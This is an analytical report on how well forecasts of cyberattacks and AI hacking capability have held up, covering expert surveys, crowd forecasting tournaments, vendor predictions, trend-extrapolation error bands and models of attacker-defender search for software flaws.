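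Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the respondents still underestimated progress in hacking. People with more varied views did worse in a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, none of which measured hacking, and the experts gave 24.6 percent. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, individual participants did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend.

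### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean, one of the survey's organisers, also published his own forecast. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the security figures for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. He fitted a curve to past Cybench scores, a step Epoch AI found missing from many survey answers.

| Forecast | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
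|---|---|---|
| Best model scores 80% on Cybench | December 2025 | exceeded |
| Best model scores 100% on Cybench | December 2026 | due at the end of the month |
| Hacking horizon of 50 minutes | December 2025 | roughly right |
| Hacking horizon of 5 hours | December 2026 | probably reached early |
| Leading US company can keep major crime groups from stealing its model | December 2026 | no public test |
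| China starts merging its AI companies into one project | mid-2026 | no public sign of it |
| China steals the best US model | early 2027 | open |

The Cybench forecast for 2025 was a little too low. It was for a company's best internal model with ten attempts at each challenge, but a public model reached 82 percent on the first attempt.

Dean's hacking horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. If the work divides evenly, the forecast of 50 minutes for the team equals about four hours for one expert, which is between Lyptus's results for a February 2026 model with a small and a large token budget. The forecast of five hours for the team equals 25 hours for one expert. Well before December 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour network attack in six of ten attempts. Neither forecast can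 be scored exactly, because Dean meant typical real hacking jobs, including vaguely specified ones, and nobody has tested models on a representative sample of those.

In Dean's forecast, the horizon doubles about every five months from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, almost the same rate that AISI measured. It then grows from 5 hours to 200,000 hours during 2027, doubling every 24 days. This faster growth depends on AI making AI research a thousand times faster. Dean's accuracy so far is good evidence for the trend he extrapolated but very little evidence for the faster growth in 2027.

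### Crowd forecasts of attacks

Most forecasts of attacks have concerned events that did not happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about critical infrastructure in 19 large countries before July 2026. The criteria were fairly easy to meet, since AI-written phishing emails and a two-hour outage could have been enough. The 67 forecasters' final probability was 4 percent, and no such attack occurred.

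Another question on the same platform, *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025), asked for a monthly count. Two public forecasting sites have run similar questions, including Metaculus' *Will there be a successful cyberattack on the 2022 FIFA World Cup* and Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* (2025).

| Question | Source | Forecasters | Crowd's forecast | Happened? |
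|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful Russian attack on critical US infrastructure before 2023 | Metaculus | 440 | 1% | no |
| Successful attack on the 2022 World Cup | Metaculus | 79 | 26% | no |
| AI cyberattack causes an infrastructure disaster of over $1 billion before 2025 | Metaculus | 82 | 0.5% | no |
| US accuses Iran of a destructive attack on its infrastructure in the second half of 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 58 | 11% | no |
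| AI-enabled state attack disrupts infrastructure before July 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 67 | 4% | no |
| 450 to 549 ransomware victims in August 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 122 | 82% | yes |

The first five forecasts add up to 0.4 expected events, and none happened. Even if all five probabilities were exactly right and the events independent, there was a 62 percent chance that none would happen, so the table cannot show that the crowds exaggerated the danger. The ransomware forecast is less impressive than it looks, because the question closed on September 1, after August had ended. The count for August 2024 was 449, so a forecast of just one more victim than the year before would also have fallen in the right range.

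A larger set of forecasts comes from a tournament that ran on Metaculus until June 2023. In *Findings from the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*, Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) report that 30 of its 31 yes/no questions resolved to "no". The crowd was on the right side of 50 percent for 28 of them. Someone who always answered "no", without knowing anything about security, would have been right 30 times.

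The organisers used a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened scores 1 + log₂ p, so a 50 percent forecast scores 0 and a 100 percent forecast of the right answer scores 1. The crowd averaged 0.43, compared with 0.29 on all of Metaculus's yes/no questions, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records averaged 0.64. But a forecaster who answered 10 percent to every question would have scored about 0.75. The crowd beat the site's average because the questions were about rare events, and it still gave those events too high a probability.

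The tournament's numerical forecasts were less accurate. Three of the six were fairly close, and the scores were about half what Metaculus usually achieves on such questions. On another numerical question, Metaculus' *What percent of ransomware victims whose data was encrypted will report paying*, the median forecast for 2022 was 27.6 percent, well below the actual 46 percent.

Cyber questions are also unusually hard to resolve. Six of the tournament's 43 had no clear answer, several because a security company had stopped publishing the statistic they relied on. In 2017, the Good Judgment Open question *Will China execute and/or sponsor a low or higher level cyber attack* ended without a result because news reports disagreed about whether China was behind an attack on the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and whether the attack had brought down its website.

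The result can also depend on which countries a question covers. McDonnell (2026), in *Europe should brace for Russian energy attacks, ex-CIA analyst says*, reports that Russian cyberattacks hit energy facilities across Poland in late December 2025. Poland was not among the 19 countries in RAND's question on AI-enabled attacks, but it belongs to NATO, so the attacks may count toward another question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024). That question asked about physical effects on energy or transport in a NATO country by the end of 2025, and the crowd's final forecast was also 4 percent. It was still unresolved in February 2026, and the answer depends on whether the attacks damaged equipment or affected the grid.

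### Thirty-five years of Pearl Harbor warnings

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012 for an attack that would destroy property and kill people. Such warnings usually have no deadline or probability, so they can't be proved wrong. A warning may also prevent the attack by persuading people to prepare for it.

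In the Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), 61% of 1,642 invited experts and others said that a major attack would cause "widespread harm" to a nation's security by 2025. Widespread harm meant significant loss of life or damage of tens of billions of dollars.

The forecast was probably wrong. The best-known attack that might count is NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017. A White House estimate put its damage at about $10 billion, spread over many countries. One could still defend the forecast by adding up years of theft, because the question did not say how to separate one major attack from many smaller ones.

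The 61 percent is a share of people, not a probability, so it has no Brier score. If everyone who said yes had thought the chance was 55 percent, and everyone who said no had thought it was 10 percent, the average estimate would have been only 37 percent. One person who answered yes explained that he would not say such harm would happen, only that the risk would exist. Jeremy Epstein of the research institute SRI International came closer to what followed. He expected billions in damage that would build up slowly enough for people to accept it as another cost.

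Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a better test, because many people expected a devastating cyberattack at a particular time. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* describes these expectations as "grand predictions" by pundits and academics. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) says the expected "kill strike" that would have left Ukraine in darkness never came, partly because Ukrainian and NATO defences mostly held. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that physical weapons seemed to have done several orders of magnitude more damage than cyberattacks to nearly every type of target that both had hit.

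Forecasters who had to give numbers were less alarmed. When Metaculus asked *How many cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure will be conducted by Russian-based hackers*, the median forecast for March to May 2022 was 0.7 attacks, and the question resolved at zero.

The lack of a catastrophe since 1991 rules out only the highest estimates of the risk. If the risk had been 20 percent every year, the chance of 35 years without a catastrophe would have been about 1 in 2,500. At 5 percent a year, it would have been 17 percent. The past may also be a poor guide now. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage.

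### Vendors' predictions and Microsoft's ratings

Security companies publish predictions every year, but most are so vague that they are hard to score. For example, "Attackers will make greater use of AI" would count as correct after almost any year. IID made an unusually testable prediction, that someone would be murdered through an internet-connected device by the end of 2014, and it turned out to be wrong.

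Chenette's master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, noted that nobody had tested the premise behind these lists, that security experts foresee more than other people. He ran 20 surveys and could not show that security professionals' forecasts differed from those of other IT staff. This is weaker evidence than an audit of forecasts against what happened, because two groups can agree and both be right. But it gives no reason to prefer a vendor's list to the guesses of a well-informed systems administrator.

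Microsoft published predictions that outsiders could check. In October 2008 it began rating how likely somebody was to write working exploit code for each newly patched flaw within about 30 days. According to CWmike's *Microsoft Exploit Predictions Right 40% of Time*, nine flaws received the top rating in the first month, which meant that reliable exploit code was likely, and four of them had exploit code within two weeks. Microsoft's Mike Reavey told TahawulTech that "we did really well" and that his team had rated nothing too low.

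Both the headline and Reavey's verdict are defensible. Four of the nine top ratings were right, which in the terms used for EPSS is an efficiency of 44 percent, and coverage was complete if nothing was rated too low. A defender would accept five false alarms to avoid missing four real exploits. Microsoft never said what probability "likely" stood for, but even if it meant 70 percent, four or fewer hits out of nine would happen by chance about one time in ten. Microsoft's *One month analysis exploitability index* (2008) also suggests that the ratings might have led customers to patch faster, which would have made the flaws less attractive to attackers. If so, some of the false alarms were exploits that the ratings helped prevent.

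The ratings still exist, but they often conflict with those from other systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four scoring systems, including CVSS, EPSS and Microsoft's index, on 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft patches, and found that they ranked the same flaws very differently. Some disagreement is expected, because some systems rate severity and others rate the likelihood of an attack. But a company that patches only the flaws rated most urgent will fix different ones depending on the system it uses.

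### Do experts underrate capability and overrate catastrophe?

The first half of this hypothesis fits recent AI systems fairly well. The AI Digest respondents were far too low on Cybench, Dean was slightly too low, and AISI's staff expected their hardest test to last longer than it did. But on the survey's four other benchmarks, the respondents were too low once, about right twice and too high once. In cryptography the errors mostly went the other way, since the pessimists on the SHA-256 panel and most forecasters of factoring records expected attacks too early.

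Whether people overestimate the chance of catastrophe depends on how they are asked. Pundits and the Pew respondents seem to have overestimated it, but crowds that had to state probabilities mostly gave low ones. The 2022–23 tournament's forecasts were somewhat too high, but its questions covered many events much less severe than a catastrophe.

The evidence on both AI hacking and catastrophe is thin. The case that experts underrate AI hacking relies heavily on one benchmark in one year, and Dean's forecast is not independent of the survey he helped to run. Only a few dozen questions about catastrophe have resolved, and no catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can tell whether a crowd that forecasts 1 percent is better calibrated than one that forecasts 4 percent. People also write questions about whatever is alarming at the time, which makes "no" the usual answer.

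### Forecasts still open

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts to predict cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
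| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In these forecasts, the median expert expects reported losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI advances quickly. Losses grew by about 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, while the forecasts for 2031 imply growth of 14 percent a year with slow AI progress and 22 percent with rapid progress. Extending the recent rate would give about $87 billion in 2031. Under rapid progress, the experts saw a one in four chance of $93 billion or more. Simple trend rules did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so $87 billion is a reasonable alternative forecast, though it is based on only three years of growth.

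The first check will be the figure for 2026, which should be available in the spring of 2027. For 2031, at most one column can be scored, because one assumes slow AI progress and the other assumes rapid progress. If progress falls in between, neither forecast will strictly apply.

The same panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031, which gives roughly 16 percent for the experts. Errors in critical infrastructure would count as well as cyberattacks, so the question could resolve "yes" without an attack.

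The loss forecasts have a similar weakness, because reported losses could reach $70 billion even if criminals became no better at breaking into computers. Fraud already accounts for most of the FBI's total, and many panel members expected AI to raise losses mainly through deepfakes and personalised messages.

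## How far ahead a security trend can be projected

The figure of $87 billion for reported losses in 2031 comes from extending three years of growth by another six. Without an error band, nobody can tell whether reported losses of $40 billion would be a surprise. Researchers have worked out how wide such a band should be for the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. Security trends can also stop holding for reasons that rarely affect the price of solar panels.

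### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a *random walk with drift*. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

y (next year) = y (this year) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a factory fire raises the price one year, the next change starts from the higher price. Someone who fits a straight line instead assumes that the cost returns to the line after every shock, which makes distant forecasts look too certain.

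A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from misestimating μ, an error that repeats in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and in longer forecasts the error in μ contributes more than the shocks. Measuring more often hardly helps, because the estimate of μ depends only on the first and last values in the record.

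Suppose an attack costs $1 million today and its cost has fallen by an average of 39 percent a year for ten years. That is a μ of −0.50, the rate Farmer and Lafond found for transistors, whose K was 0.24. The three-year forecast works out as follows:

- The central forecast is $1 million × e^(−1.5), or $223,000.
- The standard error of the logarithm is 0.24 × √(3 + 9/10), or 0.47.
- A 95 percent band extends 2.26 standard errors each way, which is a factor of 2.9 up or down. (The usual multiplier is 1.96, but K is also an estimate from only ten changes.)

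At ten years the standard error is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/10), or 1.07, and the factor is about 11.

| Horizon | Central forecast | 95 percent band | Band if shocks persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $223,000 | $76,000 to $652,000 | $58,000 to $859,000 |
| 10 years | $6,700 | $600 to $76,000 | $270 to $170,000 |

A cost of $76,000 is at the bottom of the three-year band and the top of the ten-year band. The best forecast of when the attack will become that cheap is therefore "probably in three to ten years", even though its cost has been falling fast for a decade.

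Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by forecasting costs that were already known. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every run of six yearly costs, they forecast as many later years as the data allowed, up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version implies, apparently because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. The last column of the table applies their approximate correction for this.

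Even the wider band may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving, and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Switching to another simple method would not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared these forecasts with others based on how many units manufacturers had produced. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

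Fast trends also tend to be noisy. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than any other in the data, by about 57 percent a year, and its K was 0.83. With that much noise and ten years of data, a forecast three years ahead has a band of a factor of 40 in each direction.

AI hacking ability has recently doubled about every five months, which is faster still, but estimates of that rate rest on at most two years of data. At that rate, the length of task a model can complete would grow 28-fold in two years. If the trend is as noisy as DNA sequencing was, the 95 percent band around that forecast runs from almost no growth to about 700-fold growth, even for someone who knows K exactly. The true noise may be smaller, but two years of data is too little to show it.

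### How other technology forecasts have done

Checks of old forecasts also tend to favour measured trends over opinion. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, from documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast usually counted as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30 percent of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. About 35 percent of the forecasts succeeded.

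| Method | Forecasts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in numbers | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The poor result for experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. The numerical forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 20, 42 and 68 percent, so the choice of document mattered about as much as the method. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes earlier work by Mullins's company, including a set of 1,055 verified technology forecasts. In that work, experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, and forecasts based on numerical trends were better at predicting when.

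Mullins found almost the same success rate at every horizon: 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. The scoring rule helps explain this, since a 30-year forecast could be nine years off and still succeed. But it can't be the whole explanation. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites an earlier study that used the same 30 percent rule, and there the success rate fell from about 38 percent for forecasts of up to ten years to 14 percent for longer ones.

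Kott and Perconti's own study found much higher accuracy. They took 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about weapons that fire at visible targets scored 0.50, while those about cyber and electronic warfare scored 0.94. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) had found a similar contrast in 100 forecasts from 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct.

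The 0.94 score is not much help for forecasting attacks. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed in working form anywhere by 2020, even if it was only on sale or in experimental use. That standard is closer to a proof of concept than to a weaponised attack. They also did not count technologies that forecasters missed, which they call a profound limitation. A forecaster who correctly named ten kinds of cyberattack in 1995 but left out ransomware would have had a perfect score.

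Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from such studies, including the one he had commissioned from Mullins. The original forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no way to compare their results with a simple baseline. His caution seems right, because the success rates range from 14 to 94 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as success.

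### Why security trends break

A single mathematical discovery can lower the cost of an attack more than decades of cheaper computing. The 2026 attack on the smallest test version of HAWK cut the work required by a factor of 67 million, a change equal to 75 standard deviations of the yearly noise in transistor prices. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their data, so a forecast band based on manufacturing costs does not account for a discovery like this.

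A forecaster can give a range that assumes no discovery and, separately, a probability that someone will make one. That probability is hard to estimate from a record with no discoveries. Nobody has published a practical attack on full AES in 26 years. If the chance of one had been 11 percent every year, 26 years without an attack would still have happened about one time in 20. The true chance is probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from what cryptographers know about the cipher.

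Secrecy causes a different error, because the published trend lags behind the true one. If the cost of an attack halves every year and the public learns of each improvement four years late, the true cost is a sixteenth of the published cost, although the published trend has the right slope. The slope is wrong too if the delay changes. If the delay grows from two years to four over four years, the public sees only two years' worth of progress in that time, and the attack appears to improve at half its real speed. Flame's makers had an unpublished attack, and AI companies' unreleased models could create a similar gap.

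Defenders also react to forecasts. Walker's SHA-1 estimates might have led readers to expect criminals to be forging certificates by 2018, but this didn't happen, partly because browser makers had acted on the same estimates. A reassuring forecast can make attacks more likely if people keep a weak system because of it.

One remedy is to forecast something that defenders can't easily change, such as the cost of finding a collision. Another is to attach a condition: "If fewer than half of the affected servers have the patch by March, there is a 40 percent chance of mass exploitation by June." But if at least half have the patch by then, nobody can score the forecast.

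Finally, attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so progress on a more expensive one may change nothing for years. Suppose a criminal can buy a stolen password for $100 or use an exploit that costs $50,000, and the exploit's price halves every year. The criminal keeps buying passwords for about nine years, until the exploit becomes cheaper and its use can rise suddenly. If a new login check raises the cost of getting in with a stolen password to $10,000, the switch comes in less than two and a half years. A projection based on past attacks would miss the switch in both cases, because the use of exploits stays flat until then.

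### When both sides search harder

A trend could also break because attackers and defenders both invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that such growth may benefit attackers at first and defenders later. They measure the balance by dividing the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. If a defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $500,000, the balance is 2, and a higher number means an easier attack. They point out that this ratio can change as budgets grow, whereas some earlier writers defined it as fixed.

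One of their illustrations is a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. They expect a similar effect when both sides search a program for undiscovered flaws.

In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search independently, each finding a share p of the flaws, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. This leaves the attacker with an average of 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws.

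| Share each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When the attacker and defender both find few of the flaws, extra searching mostly helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defender's coverage. Once both find most of the flaws, extra searching closes those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect *gap exploitation* and the second *defensive saturation*.

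The table also suggests that the argument should give defenders only limited comfort. The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, but an attacker may need only one. In this example, an attacker is almost certain to have one until both sides find well over 90 percent of the flaws, so defenders could be past the peak for years before they noticed any benefit.

The result also depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix only a share f, the attacker is left with 100 × p × (1 − f × p) flaws. When f is one half or less, that number keeps rising until both sides find everything, so growth on both sides always favours the attacker. This is a serious concern because companies leave most of their open vulnerabilities unpatched in any given month.

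The defender does better if the two sides' searches are not independent. If both run the same AI model on the same program, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a vendor that runs it before release and fixes the flaws it finds leaves little for an attacker with the same model. Vendors therefore gain a lot from early access to a new model, and attackers gain from having a model that the vendor lacks.

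### Whether flaws run out

Defenders can reach saturation only if a program's flaws are limited in number and developers don't add new ones as fast as they fix old ones. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws made software noticeably better. He could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods, as they would if the supply were practically endless.

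In that case, fixing one flaw does little good unless an attacker would have found the same one. In a mailing-list debate about the paper, Rescorla (2004) argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect any break-ins from it. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

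Overlap between separate searches for flaws also helps estimate how many are left. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another team independently finds 50, including 10 of the same ones. The first team found a fifth of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all of them, which puts the total at around 200. If all 40 had been on the second team's list, the estimate would be 50, and nearly all of them would have been found. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the teams' findings overlap more than they would by chance, and this method underestimates the total.

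In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found evidence that flaws do become scarcer. They followed 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported, 62 percent were already in the code when the study began, and reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time. But the decline was slow, and it started later and was less steep than Ozment had estimated from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

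*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. A program that gets a lot of new code every year may therefore never run out of flaws, even if its oldest parts do.

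Falling reports could also mean that fewer people are looking. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore measure effort as much as the supply of flaws. This weakens the case for depletion. It weakens Rescorla's case equally, because a constant rate could hide a shrinking supply if people were searching harder every year.

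The surge in disclosures from the AI searches of 2026 suggests that many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered in software as a whole. It is poor evidence about any one program, because many of the new reports may concern code that nobody had examined closely before.

AI makes possible a better test of whether a program is running out of flaws to find. A researcher can run the same model on the same version of the program with the same budget each time, which holds effort constant in a way nobody could with human volunteers. If the first $10,000 run finds 20 flaws, the second finds 8 new ones and the third finds 2, then the flaws that model can find are running out. A stronger model might still find 20 more, and attackers who got it before the vendor did could exploit them.
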